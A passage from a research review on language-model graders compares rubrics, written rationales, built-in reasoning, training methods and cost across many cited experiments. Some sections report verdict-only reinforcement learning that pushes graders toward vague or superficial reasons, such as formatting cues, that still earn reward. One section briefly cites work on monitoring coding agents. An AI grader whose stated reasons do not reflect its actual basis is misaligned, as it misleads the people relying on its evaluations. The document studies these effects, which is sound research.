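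Without the official answer, reasoning effort also began to matter. Luna's scores differed from the full-rubric consensus by an average of 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort. This fits the overlap in GPT-4o's results, although Lin varied internal reasoning and Yamauchi and colleagues varied written reasons. In both experiments, more reasoning partly made up for a missing standard but added little when the standard was provided.

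Graders still need criteria, but an official answer can supply them implicitly. For the leaf question, the official answer would probably read "chlorophyll absorbs red and blue light and reflects green", and a competent grader could reconstruct all three criteria from that. It couldn't reconstruct an unusual marking policy, such as the rule in Mao and colleagues' trigonometry problem that an early slip invalidated the later proof.

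The result is also weak evidence about essays. Three of the 12 questions were essays with no official answer, so the first ablation had already removed the whole standard for them. The graders scored the six writers' essays within 0.04 of one another whatever guidance they had, and Lin notes that only human raters could establish whether the essays were really that similar. Other evidence is mixed. A rubric and written reasons together added almost nothing when Mistral-7B scored school essays. But in *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (Thieffry and Martinc, 2026), removing only the level definitions from a readability prompt lowered one model's Spearman correlation with the reference levels from 0.598 to 0.465.

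### Consistent graders can still disagree with people

No human marked Lin's answer sheets, so the intraclass correlation compares the six graders only with one another. If all six gave the same undeserved point to the same answers, the correlation would not show the error. With the full rubric, the blank sheet always scored zero and the official answers averaged 0.990, so the graders were right at both ends of the scale, but partial credit, the hard part of marking, lies between them.

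The coefficient can also fall without any increase in disagreement. It was only 0.466 on six other questions whose sources published no scoring criteria, yet the graders' scores for the same answer were about as close together as on questions with detailed criteria. The graders gave every answer much the same score, so little of the variance in scores came from differences between answers. Some of the drop to 0.628 probably has the same cause.

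When Yamauchi and colleagues removed the criteria but kept the reference answer, as in Lin's first ablation, the consistency of the scores GPT-4o gave after its reasons barely changed (0.908 to 0.909). However, the correlation of those scores with human scores fell from 0.666 to 0.591. If the experiment had measured only consistency, the criteria would have seemed redundant there too.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three language models and a classifier the same criteria for texts that people had already rated. On all seven collections with graded criteria, the four graders agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For learner essays, the average kappa was 0.38 between graders and 0.18 between graders and labels, while the kappa between human raters was 0.50. The researchers wrote the graders' rubrics, but the human raters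 had followed each collection's own instructions, so unstated rating conventions may explain part of the gap between graders and labels.

A grader can base a hallucinated rating on the reference answer instead of the student's answer. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) replaced students' science answers with fixed strings such as the single word "solution". The grader, Qwen 2.5-72B, rejected over 90% of these inputs. In some of the cases it failed to reject, it ignored the nearly empty answer and reconstructed a correct justification from the reference answer in its prompt.

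### When criteria helped less, or hurt

Two older studies found that adding criteria could have little effect on accuracy or even lower it. The models they used are long out of date, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

Zeng, Yu and colleagues built LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of responses in which one follows the instruction and the other doesn't. In 319 adversarial pairs, the worse response tends to look better, for example because its tone is more polished. The researchers added three rules to a bare prompt. The main rule was to put faithful execution of the instruction first. They then tried two additions to the rules. In one, the model explained its choice before making it. In the other, it first wrote at most three questions for judging responses to that particular instruction, such as whether the response gives exactly three health tips, and then chose without explaining.

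The table gives percent accuracy on the adversarial pairs, where guessing would score 50.

| Grader | Bare prompt | Rules | Rules and reasons | Rules and own questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1 | 80.8 | 76.6 | 82.0 |
| PaLM 2 | 60.7 | 65.2 | 55.1 | 66.1 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 32.6 | 37.1 | 39.0 | 38.3 |
| ChatGPT | 32.0 | 30.6 | 33.2 | 37.3 |

The rules helped every model except ChatGPT, whose scores were low partly because the researchers had kept pairs that ChatGPT-based graders judged wrongly. Adding written reasoning to the rules erased about half of GPT-4's gain and left PaLM 2 scoring lower than it did with the bare prompt. Zeng and colleagues observed that the reasoning often favoured the superficially better response even more strongly.

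The self-written questions improved on the rules for all four models. Here the model also wrote something before judging, but it wrote a standard without seeing either response, so a polished answer could not influence what it wrote. This is suggestive evidence that what a grader writes first matters more than whether it writes, though the gain for GPT-4 was only 1.2 points.

Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel had four models rate 1,056 short stories on six qualities, including coherence, empathy and surprise. Asking for an explanation barely changed the correlation with human ratings. Adding the guidelines that the human raters had used tended to lower it. When the task was to rank the systems that had written the stories, adding the guidelines to the request for an explanation lowered Llama-2-13B's average correlation from 0.63 to 0.45.

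The prompts ended with "Rating:", so the explanations would mostly have come after the score, and the study can't show what effect reasoning first would have had. A mismatch between the prompt's criteria and the raters', which Chiang and Lee encountered, can't explain the drop, because these prompts used the raters' own guidelines. But the guidelines were hard to apply. The lowest level for surprise covered both endings that were obvious from the start and endings that made no sense, which are nearly opposite faults. The human raters also didn't agree closely with one another, so their ratings were a noisy target.

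The best of the four models, Beluga-13B, also had trouble using the guidelines in its explanations. Chhun and colleagues asked three people to check each of 100 explanations, and the checkers judged that 13% broke the guidelines and 31% made claims without pointing to anything in the story.

Better wording may fix some of this. In *Why Machines Misread Pedagogical Quality*, a 2026 experiment on rating pretest questions, the model treated words like "explain" and "why" as signs that a question required analysis, even when it tested only understanding. The paper reports that agreement with human ratings improved after the researchers gave each level examples and an explicit decision rule. They wrote those rules after studying the model's mistakes, which makes improvement on similar questions easier to achieve. However, a grader that follows precise criteria closely may miss an error they don't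 mention.

### One criterion at a time, or all together

Adding criteria can mean having the grader read the whole rubric and return every verdict in one reply, or having it judge each criterion in a separate call. The usual argument for separate calls is that they reduce the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences every sub-score.

Scoring each criterion in a separate call often helps, but not always by much. Zhang and colleagues found that judging all criteria in one batch lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings, while Rao and Callison-Burch's main conclusions about their graders held whether criteria were judged together or separately. Human raters also show halo, where the impression from one criterion affects scores on the others. Sunkavalli could compare models and people on the same scoring scheme for two sets of school essays, and in both sets no model showed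 more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters.

Separate calls may also fail to produce separate judgments. *Inside the Scorer* (2026) examined 25 base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The researchers could partly distinguish the essay criteria in the models' internal activity. But when they pushed that activity in the direction associated with one criterion, the score moved as if the essay's overall quality had changed. The cause may lie in the models, in halo among the human ratings, or in both. Chatbots may behave differently, but if they don't, a rationale with a paragraph for each criterion could be repeating one overall impression.

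### How many levels, and in what order

Rao and Callison-Burch tested Autorubric on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. On the one yes-or-no criterion, factual accuracy, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label in 87% of cases. On four graded criteria, it matched exactly in 38% to 58% of cases and was within one level in 85% to 93%. Factual accuracy may be easier to judge than helpfulness or naturalness, so the difference doesn't show that yes-or-no criteria are better.

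Deng and colleagues kept the subject matter fixed while Qwen 2.5-72B graded science answers with two labels (correct or incorrect), then three, then five. Accuracy fell from 76% with two labels to 57% with five, and kappa from 0.51 to 0.34. They call this rubric complexity, but they varied the number of labels, not the number of criteria. The five labels also include categories such as "contradictory" and "irrelevant", so using them isn't quite the same as grading on a finer scale. The model often labelled irrelevant answers partially correct, which would give students undeserved credit in a real exam.

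A more detailed description of a graded scale doesn't always help. In Yamauchi and colleagues' experiment, describing only the lowest and highest of the five levels gave a slightly higher correlation with human scores than describing all five.

Even the order of the criteria can change the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) had six open-weight models score stories on six criteria and news summaries on four, with all the criteria for a text scored in one reply. The list was rotated so that each criterion appeared in every position equally often. Position had a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of model and criterion. In the largest case, Qwen3.5-9B's average score for one criterion differed by 0.80 points on a five-point scale between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions.

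The prompt forbade explanations, so we don't know whether written reasons would have reduced this effect. A related test gives some reason to doubt that they would. The graders wrote feedback before choosing from a list of level descriptions, but the order of the list still affected their choices. Gemma-3-27B chose the last description for 31.4% of summaries and the first for 11.5%, although each score had appeared equally often in each position. Telling the models to check the levels step by step reduced the average bias by only 8%, while giving them two worked examples reduced it by 34%.

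Averaging over several random orders works better. In the test of level order, among the models that benefited, averaging over three orders achieved about two-thirds of the improvement in agreement with humans that ten orders did. Xu and colleagues found the same kind of gain from varying the order of the criteria in six of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Comparisons of prompts with and without criteria should therefore use more than one order, because otherwise part of the apparent effect of the criteria may come from their positions in the list.

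## How do criterion-bound rationales compare with unconstrained and built-in reasoning?

A grader's prompt can require a criterion-bound rationale, which addresses the criteria one at a time, or ask for unconstrained step-by-step reasoning. Many current models also have built-in reasoning, which they learned in training and which developers can often adjust or turn off. Nobody seems to have compared all three on the same texts with the same grader, so the evidence comes from experiments that test one or two at a time.

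### Why the older advice doesn't carry over

The standard advice of 2022 and 2023 was to tell a model to think step by step before answering. The models of that time usually answered at once unless someone asked for reasoning. With built-in reasoning, a requested rationale $r$ only adds to working the model has already done. If $t$ is the trace of that earlier working, which the model usually writes in a separate channel before its visible reply, the sum over rationales becomes

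$$p(s \mid x, c) = \sum_t p(t \mid x, c) \sum_r p(r \mid x, c, t)\; p(s \mid x, c, t, r)$$

If the reasoning trace for the leaf answer ends in "so this earns a 2", the rationale only explains a score the model has already reached, even though the rationale comes before the score in the reply.

Built-in reasoning also differs in how it is trained. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning Is Not Free* that developers usually train it on problems with checkable answers, not specifically on judging. Whether the skill carries over to grading has to be tested. A model without this training can still write a rationale when asked, but nobody rewarded it for reasoning that led to correct answers.

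Turning reasoning on also produces very different amounts of reasoning in different models. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five leading models on moral scenarios with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the models averaged from 33 reasoning tokens per call (Claude) to 2,639 (Qwen3.5). Agreement among the models was nearly the same in both modes, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 in one and 0.79 in the other.

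### Readability ratings under four regimes

The closest comparison of requested and built-in reasoning is the readability study by Thieffry and Martinc. Five open models predicted the levels people had assigned to texts in four collections. Newsela contains English news articles rewritten for US grades 2 to 12, and OneStopEnglish has articles at three levels for learners of English. WeeBit covers five age groups between 7 and 16, and Učbeniki contains Slovene textbooks for 13 school grades. The study used 481 to 567 texts from each collection, and the main prompts defined every level.

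The researchers compared four scoring methods. In direct scoring, the model returned only a level. In the second method, the prompt required models without a reasoning mode to write a free-text analysis before the level. In the third, models with a reasoning mode used their built-in reasoning. In two-pass scoring, one call analysed the text and a second call chose the level from the text and the analysis. The prompt defined the levels but prescribed no structure for the prompted analysis, so that analysis tests unconstrained reasoning rather than criterion-bound rationales.

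The table gives the average change from direct scoring by the same models.

| Regime | Models | Spearman | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in reasoning | GLM-4.7-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B | +0.136 | +0.186 |
| Prompted rationale | phi-4, gemma-3-27b | +0.006 | −0.027 |
| Separate analysis pass | All four | −0.004 | −0.045 |

The fifth model, gpt-oss-20b, can't fully turn off its reasoning, so it has no direct score for comparison. Built-in reasoning improved both measures on all four collections. Thieffry and Martinc conclude that reasoning helps only when the model produces it natively, although they also credit chain-of-thought prompting in their abstract.

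That conclusion is a little too strong, because different models sit behind each row. The prompted rationale may have done little because phi-4 and gemma gain little from any reasoning. The two-pass regime is more informative because it was also tested on GLM and Qwen. Averaging the reported scores without labelled examples gives GLM a Spearman correlation of 0.58 with direct scoring, 0.68 with a separate analysis pass and 0.73 with built-in reasoning. Qwen's average kappa is 0.30, 0.46 and 0.61. For both models, the separate pass produced at least half the gain that built-in reasoning did. However, Thieffry and Martinc don't specify whether built-in reasoning was off during the two calls. If it was on, it could explain the gain from the separate pass.

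The averages also include prompts with zero to three labelled examples per level, and examples seem to provide some of the same benefit as reasoning. The first example raised the Spearman correlation by 0.080 for direct scoring but by only 0.016 for built-in reasoning. Without examples, the prompted rationale raised the correlation by about 0.04 for phi-4 and gemma, though its effect on kappa was still close to zero.

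Small differences like these may be noise. Thieffry and Martinc ran Qwen with built-in reasoning twice on the same 567 OneStopEnglish texts, at a temperature of zero but with different hardware and context lengths. With one example per level, 23.1% of its predictions changed and the Spearman correlation changed by 0.122. Without examples, 11.3% of predictions changed and the correlation changed by 0.049. They attribute this mainly to tiny numerical differences that grow over hundreds of generated tokens, and they warn against treating smaller differences between configurations as effects. The gain of 0.136 from built-in reasoning is only slightly larger than 0.122, but it is an average over many comparisons and has the same sign on every collection. The change of 0.006 from a prompted rationale is too small to distinguish from zero.

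The definitions mattered more than the prompted rationale. In direct scoring, removing them but keeping the scale lowered every model's average Spearman correlation. Apart from Qwen's large drop, the correlation fell from 0.556 to 0.490 for GLM, from 0.727 to 0.670 for gemma and from 0.537 to 0.524 for phi-4. The average drop across the four models was 0.067, and kappa fell by 0.036 to 0.116. The researchers didn't remove the definitions from prompts that called for reasoning, so we don't know whether reasoning could have made up for their absence.

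Thieffry and Martinc always took the single most likely level so that they could treat all four regimes alike, which probably put direct scoring at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues found that direct scoring gains most from taking the mean instead, so a user who has access to the probabilities could see a smaller advantage for reasoning.

On some texts, a simple formula did better than even the best configuration. On the complete collections, Qwen with built-in reasoning and one example per level had a Spearman correlation of 0.788 on Newsela, while average sentence length reached 0.948. Newsela's editors shorten sentences to make articles easier, so the formula partly measures their edits. On the Slovene textbooks, Qwen outperformed the best formula, with a correlation of 0.753 against 0.442.

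### The same model with reasoning on and off

Testing the same model with reasoning on and off keeps differences between models from affecting the comparison. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* did this with three small Qwen 3 models on RewardBench, showing each pair of responses in both orders. It also tested the models with reasoning off and a rubric in the prompt, using a separate rubric for each part of the benchmark. The table gives percent accuracy for the two larger models.

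| Grader | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, neither | 86.5 | 46.6 | 71.6 | 65.8 |
| 1.7B, rubric | 87.3 | 49.7 | 84.5 | 63.4 |
| 1.7B, built-in reasoning | 93.0 | 60.1 | 71.7 | 86.9 |
| 4B, neither | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| 4B, rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 |
| 4B, built-in reasoning | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 |

The "reasoning" category consists of mathematics and coding problems. Built-in reasoning added about 20 points there for both models, while the rubric added almost nothing. The rubric helped more on safety, where it added 11 to 13 points, while built-in reasoning added 3.5 points for the 4B model and almost nothing for the 1.7B model.

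This makes sense because a grader can find an error in a proof by working through it, but it can't work out by reasoning alone whether a hedged refusal counts as a good response, which is a matter of the benchmark's policy. The safety rubrics defined a correct refusal and penalised the refusal of harmless requests. Exam marking rules, such as the rule that an early slip invalidates a later proof, are also matters of policy.

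A model can also be too weak to benefit from either reasoning or a rubric. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% accuracy on difficult chat and safety with reasoning on, and its safety accuracy fell when it received the rubric.

The experiment measures $A_{00}$, $A_{01}$ and $A_{10}$ but not $A_{11}$, the condition with both a rubric and built-in reasoning. So we can't tell from the table whether the 4B model would have combined 95% on safety with 96% on mathematics and coding, though that seems a reasonable guess. The experiment also doesn't directly test criterion-bound rationales, since the rubric condition didn't require the model to work through the criteria in writing.

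Zhang, Zhang and colleagues ran similar comparisons with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench, a test with difficult pairs of responses. Reasoning again improved accuracy most in mathematics and coding. It gave limited gains on safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes lowered accuracy there. The potential benefit also shrank as model size increased, because larger models already judged well without reasoning.

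Their case analysis suggests why reasoning can hurt. In some failures, the grader widened the evaluation to include irrelevant considerations. These are invented criteria, like the unconstrained grader's complaint that the leaf answer never mentioned photosynthesis. A criterion-bound rationale should help with this kind of error in particular, because the prompt provides a place only for the stated criteria. The analysis doesn't test this, and a grader could still include the photosynthesis complaint under one of those criteria.

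The researchers also trained a router, a small model that decides case by case whether the grader should reason. Leaving aside the terms they add for robustness, the router should turn reasoning on when

$$r_1 - r_0 > \lambda\,(c_1 - c_0)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the chances of a correct verdict with and without reasoning, $c_1$ and $c_0$ are the costs, and $\lambda$ is the weight the user gives to cost. On data similar to its training data, the router matched and often beat the accuracy of reasoning every time, at about half the cost. It could beat reasoning every time only if reasoning spoiled some verdicts that the grader got right without it.

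### When the grader already has the answer

The advantage of reasoning in mathematics can disappear when the prompt includes the correct answer. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small models a question, a reference answer and another model's solution, and asked whether the solution was correct. The graders had either ten tokens for a verdict or up to 8,192 tokens to reason first. Thirteen models supported both formats, and each made 64,824 judgments per format.

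The quick verdict was more accurate on mathematics for eight of the 13 models, while reasoning was more accurate for eight on general questions, which mostly test common sense. The largest single change was on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, where reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6%.

The mathematics result appears to contradict the Qwen comparisons because the tasks differ. A RewardBench grader has to work out which of two solutions is right. A grader with a reference answer only has to check whether two numbers match, so it has little to reason about. Similarly, reasoning effort mattered for Lin's exam graders only when they didn't have the official answer.

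The two prompts also differed in that the quick one told the grader to look only at the final answer, which was all that determined the correct label. A grader that reasoned at length might reject a solution that reached the right number through a bad step. That would count as an error in the experiment, though a teacher might not consider it one. Part of what Laddha and colleagues describe as overthinking could therefore be the grader applying a stricter standard.

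The ranking changed for open-ended scoring. Phi-4, a model without built-in reasoning, was the most accurate on the right-or-wrong questions, at 89.6%, but its scores for chatbot conversations had a Spearman correlation of only 0.21 with the reference scores. Phi-4-Reasoning, the version trained to reason, was slightly less accurate on the right-or-wrong questions (88.2%) but had the highest correlation on the conversations, 0.57. The reference scores came from two much larger models, so the correlations measure agreement with stronger graders, not with people.

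### Agreement with human markers

Most of the large gains from built-in reasoning are in accuracy on questions with a verifiable answer, where the grader improves partly by getting better at solving the problem. These gains don't necessarily bring closer agreement with human ratings, because raters can legitimately disagree in ways that calculation can't settle.

Frohn (2026), in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, directly measured how well model graders agreed with people on 900 short conversations in which high-school students explained their answers to mathematics questions. Three trained raters judged each conversation on two or three yes-or-no criteria, and their majority vote was the reference. The model graders received a detailed rubric, with notes and examples, and judged one criterion per call. The table gives Cohen's kappa,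 which equals weighted kappa when there are only two possible scores.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 Nano | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or minimal | 0.701 | 0.756 | 0.750 | – | 0.713 |
| Low | 0.760 | 0.705 | 0.700 | 0.794 | 0.710 |
| Medium | 0.759 | 0.752 | 0.743 | 0.788 | 0.782 |
| High | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.742 | 0.793 | 0.771 |

Higher reasoning effort significantly improved accuracy across all the models pooled together, but the effect varied by model. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose by 0.06 with a little reasoning and did not rise further with a lot. Its two smaller versions did worse with a little reasoning than with none, but recovered at higher settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model, and its accuracy hardly changed with the setting.

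Some of these differences are small compared with other sources of variation. With reasoning off, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased Nano's kappa from 0.564 to 0.750, a bigger change than any that reasoning produced. Frohn's graders also had precise criteria from the start, and the comparison of criteria with written reasons suggests that reasoning adds less in that case. But built-in reasoning still helped with the readability texts, which also came with definitions, so good criteria don't always make it redundant.

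The effect of built-in reasoning also depends on the model family. *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (2025) tested an earlier generation of reasoning models as evaluators of translations and summaries. On translation, OpenAI's o3-mini beat graders without built-in reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller models trained on its output mostly did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts. R1 and those smaller models did better than their counterparts on some measures of summary quality. Training a model to reason about mathematics apparently doesn't guarantee better judgments of translations.

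A strong grader may also gain less from built-in reasoning when it already has to write a long rationale. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that when the prompt required a long structured rationale, built-in reasoning helped small graders but made essentially no difference to the leading models. GPT-5.4 did gain from reasoning in Frohn's test, where its replies averaged only 43 tokens without it. These results are consistent with the idea that a structured rationale can replace much of the hidden reasoning in a strong model. But the two tests used different tasks and reference labels, and Apollo's labels came from other models.

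### What happens without the explanation

A grader without built-in reasoning, or with it switched off, may still depend on the explanation it writes before its verdict. In the test mentioned earlier, Qwen3-30B became much less consistent on hard comparisons when it no longer wrote explanations. The test covered 13 models and 650 questions with six answers each, and the graders compared every pair of answers in both orders. It mainly measured how often a grader's two verdicts on the same pair conflicted, so it needed no human labels.

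When the prompt forbade an explanation, conflict rates rose for 10 of the 13 models on the easy set, where the answers differed clearly in quality. On the hard set, where the answers were close in quality, conflict rates rose for seven models and fell for six. Qwen3-30B's rate rose from 41% to 65%, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 47% to 35%.

The researchers attribute this to ability, suggesting that weak models need the explanation and strong ones don't. That fits Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-8B, but not GPT-4o-mini, one of the weaker graders, which went from 50% to 42% on the hard set without explanations, or the small Qwen3-4B, which hardly changed. Several of the 13 graders, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, also have built-in reasoning, so the instruction may have removed only the visible part of their working.

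The same researchers had a grader write a rubric once per question and then apply it to all the answer pairs, which reduced the conflict rate on hard comparisons by 16.1%. They suggest that a fixed rubric stops graders from changing their standard from one pair to the next. This result is some of the better evidence for criterion-bound grading, because the graders were already writing free explanations when they had no fixed rubric. But the conflict rate measures only consistency, and a grader can consistently apply a bad rubric.

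### What reasoning costs

Hidden reasoning tokens still cost money, and estimates of the overhead vary widely. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B used 3.4 times as many tokens with reasoning on a set of safety comparisons and 11.2 times as many on a general set. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* reports that reasoning multiplied total computation for the 1.7B and 4B models by only 1.3 to 2.9. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt multiplied it by seven to nine, and adding a rubric multiplied it by 1.2 to 1.3.

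Much of the variation probably comes from what the researchers count. The price of a call is

$$\text{cost} = n_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}$$

where $n_{\text{in}}$ is the number of tokens the model reads, $n_{\text{out}}$ is the number it writes, including hidden reasoning, and the $p$ terms are prices per token. Frohn's prompts averaged 1,030 tokens. At high effort, GPT-5.4 wrote 236 tokens per call instead of 43, about 5.5 times as many, but the price of 1,000 calls less than doubled, from $3.22 to $6.12. For a long essay with a long rubric, reasoning would add proportionally less.

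The name of an effort setting doesn't reliably indicate its cost. In Frohn's cost sample, Gemini 3 Flash used no reasoning tokens at low effort, 716 at medium and 417 at high. Switching models is often better value than changing the setting. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning cost $0.27 per 1,000 calls and came within 0.013 of GPT-5.4's best kappa, while Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort beat every GPT-5.4 setting for $3.88.

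### Structure or length?

Criterion-bound rationales usually differ from unconstrained ones in length as well as structure. If they work better, the reason could be that the grader addressed each criterion or that it reasoned at greater length before scoring. No published experiment seems to vary structure while holding length constant, so it is unknown how much of any improvement comes from structure.

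The available evidence on rationale length is correlational. Among Apollo Research's 16 graders, the average length of the rationale had almost no relation to how well the grader's scores tracked the reference scores (a correlation of 0.11). Rangel and Davalos found similarly little relation among their essay graders. Apollo's researchers take this as a sign that the structure of a rationale, rather than its length, improves scoring. But all of their graders had to follow the same structure, so the comparison can't show whether structure matters. It also compares different models, so if weaker models wrote longer rationales, that could hide any benefit of extra length within each model.

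Zeng and colleagues came a little closer to comparing criterion-bound with unconstrained rationales. They found that GPT-4 judged better after writing a few questions of its own than after explaining its choice. But GPT-4 wrote the questions before seeing either response, and the study did not equalise the amount of writing.

A proper test would give one grader two prompts with the same rubric, with built-in reasoning off. One prompt would require a quotation and a verdict for each criterion, and the other would ask for free reasoning of about the same length, perhaps 80 words for the leaf answer. Repeating the test with built-in reasoning on would show whether the structure still matters when the model has already reasoned about the answer.

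The length limit would have to be part of the prompt, because *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* found that models write more reasoning about texts they rate poorly. If we instead took outputs written without a limit and compared those of equal length, we would also be selecting by score, and the two groups of texts would no longer be comparable.

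## Does training a grader to reason before scoring make the rationale more useful?

Most of the graders described so far were general-purpose models following a prompt, with no training in telling useful reasons from useless ones. Developers can also train a grader to write reasons before a score, usually by having it imitate good rationales or by using reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts. Both methods can improve the scores, but they improve the reasons much less reliably.

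### Copying rationales or rewarding verdicts

Imitation starts with a collection of graded texts, each with a rationale written by a person or a stronger model. Training makes those rationales and scores more probable by minimising

$$-\sum_{k} \log p(r_k \mid x, c, r_{<k}) \;-\; \log p(s \mid x, c, r)$$

where $r_k$ is the $k$-th token of the rationale and $r_{<k}$ is the part before it. A rationale of 200 tokens contributes 200 terms and the score only one or two, so nearly all of the training concerns the wording. A small grader could learn to sound like an examiner without learning to find what an examiner would find. It also learns any mistakes in the rationales it copies.

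Reinforcement learning doesn't need example rationales. The grader makes several attempts at the same case, each with a rationale and a verdict, and a program gives an attempt 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely, including every word of their rationales. Let $q(r)$ be the probability that the verdict is correct after rationale $r$, and $\bar{q}$ the average over all the rationales the grader currently writes. In the simplest version of the method, training pushes $r$ up or down in proportion to

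$$p(r \mid x, c)\,\big(q(r) - \bar{q}\big)$$

This expression does not depend on whether $r$ is true, so training makes true reasons more common only if they lead to correct verdicts more often than the grader's other reasons do.

Suppose a grader has to choose the better of two responses. In 40% of its attempts, it checks the facts and is right 90% of the time. In the other 60%, it picks the response with neater formatting and is right 70% of the time. Checking is more accurate than the 78% average, so training favours it, although 54% of the rewarded attempts relied on formatting. But if the neater response is the better one in 90% of the training pairs, checking has no advantage. For a weak model that often makes mistakes when it checks, training would favour formatting.

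This problem is worse when the verdict has only two options. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH* that bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer in mathematics, but a grader choosing between two responses can easily be right by luck. A longer scale doesn't remove the problem, since the grader that gave the leaf answer a 2 for not mentioning photosynthesis would still earn the full reward.

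### From Prometheus to J1

*Prometheus* (2023), a grader built on the open model Llama 2, is an early example of imitation. Its input is an instruction, a response, a reference answer that would score 5, and a rubric that describes each score for one criterion. The same prompt is used in training and in grading, and it requires detailed feedback "strictly based on the given score rubric", followed by an integer from 1 to 5. This feedback is close to a criterion-bound rationale, though it doesn't have to include quotations.

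In 2024, researchers added written reasoning to reward models, the graders that supply rewards for training, which had usually produced only a number. *Generative Verifiers* (2024), from Google, trained a grader to give its verdict as ordinary text, which lets it reason first, and compared it with reward models that only output a score. Critique-out-Loud reward models (2024) write a critique before giving the reward.

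The effect of training on critiques depends heavily on their quality. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) compared reward models trained with and without critiques from other models. A reward model built from LLaMA-7B had an accuracy of 54.5% on the reasoning part of RewardBench without critiques, 75.0% with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo, and only 43.1% with critiques from the much weaker Llama-2-7B-Chat. A reward model built from a larger, 35-billion-parameter model improved slightly with the weak critiques (71.8% to 73.9%), perhaps because it could discount the bad ones.

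*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning instead. The training data consisted of 22,000 pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. For chatbot requests, the worse response was a model's answer to a distorted version of the request. For mathematics problems, it was a solution with the wrong answer. Llama graders with 8 and 70 billion parameters wrote their reasoning and a verdict on each pair, and the main reward depended only on whether the verdict was correct.

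The table compares the 70B grader with the untrained model and two alternatives. One is a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's general reasoning. The other, EvalPlanner, was trained on the same 22,000 pairs, but by learning to prefer some of its written evaluations to others. PPE has one part based on human preferences and one based on questions with checkable answers. JudgeBench counts a verdict only if it is correct with the responses in both orders.

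| 70B grader | PPE, human preferences | PPE, correctness | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama | 65.9 | 65.7 | 85.4 | 48.6 |
| Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 66.1 | 71.1 | 86.9 | 46.0 |
| EvalPlanner | 65.6 | 70.2 | 93.8 | 56.6 |
| J1 | 66.3 | 72.9 | 93.3 | 60.0 |

Reinforcement learning improved the large J1 grader over the untrained model by 7.2 points on the checkable questions but by only 0.4 points on agreement with human preferences. The 8B grader gained about four points on each.

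Whitehouse and colleagues observe that J1 learned to list criteria, write its own reference answer and recheck the responses. These steps are sensible, but the reward doesn't measure whether the criteria belong to the task or whether the reference answer is correct. Telling the grader to plan its evaluation before carrying it out made little difference (85.8% on RewardBench, compared with 85.7%). In a version that scores one response at a time, the reward depends only on which response gets the higher score. Scores of 6 and 7 therefore get the same reward as scores of 1 and 9, and a 7 doesn't have to match any particular level in a rubric.

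The main J1 results don't include a grader trained to give only the verdict, so they can't separate the benefits of reasoning and training. *StepWiser* (2025), which trains a grader to judge individual stretches of another model's reasoning, reports that both contributed. But a written rationale isn't essential, since *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) trained graders without step-by-step rationales and used their confidence as the reward. That confidence keeps information that a rationale may remove.

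### Better verdicts, worse reasons

JudgeLRM and RM-R1, two projects from spring 2025, also used reinforcement learning to build graders that reason. Later work examined how this training affects the reasons graders give.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) breaks human explanations of preferences into separate points and counts how many a grader also finds. In one example, two responses offer adverts for an app called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both correctly preferred response B. The human expert's reasons included that response A left out the app's name and exceeded the limit. o3 found three of the expert's four points. o3-mini found none, and instead praised B for its emoji and for *stating* that its adverts were under 100 characters.

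Before training, the grader recovered 25.1% of the human points in general tasks and 23.9% in creative writing. After training on verdicts alone, these figures fell to 21.1% and 16.8%. When training also rewarded matching the human reasons, the grader recovered 37.2% and 25.3%.

A lower match with human reasons doesn't necessarily mean more false reasons, since people and models can notice different things. The wording of the rationales is more informative. After verdict-only training, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. The grader also replaced specific evidence with vague remarks such as "the code has a logical error". Many of these remarks could be true, but they're too vague to determine a verdict, so the training mainly damages the decision link.

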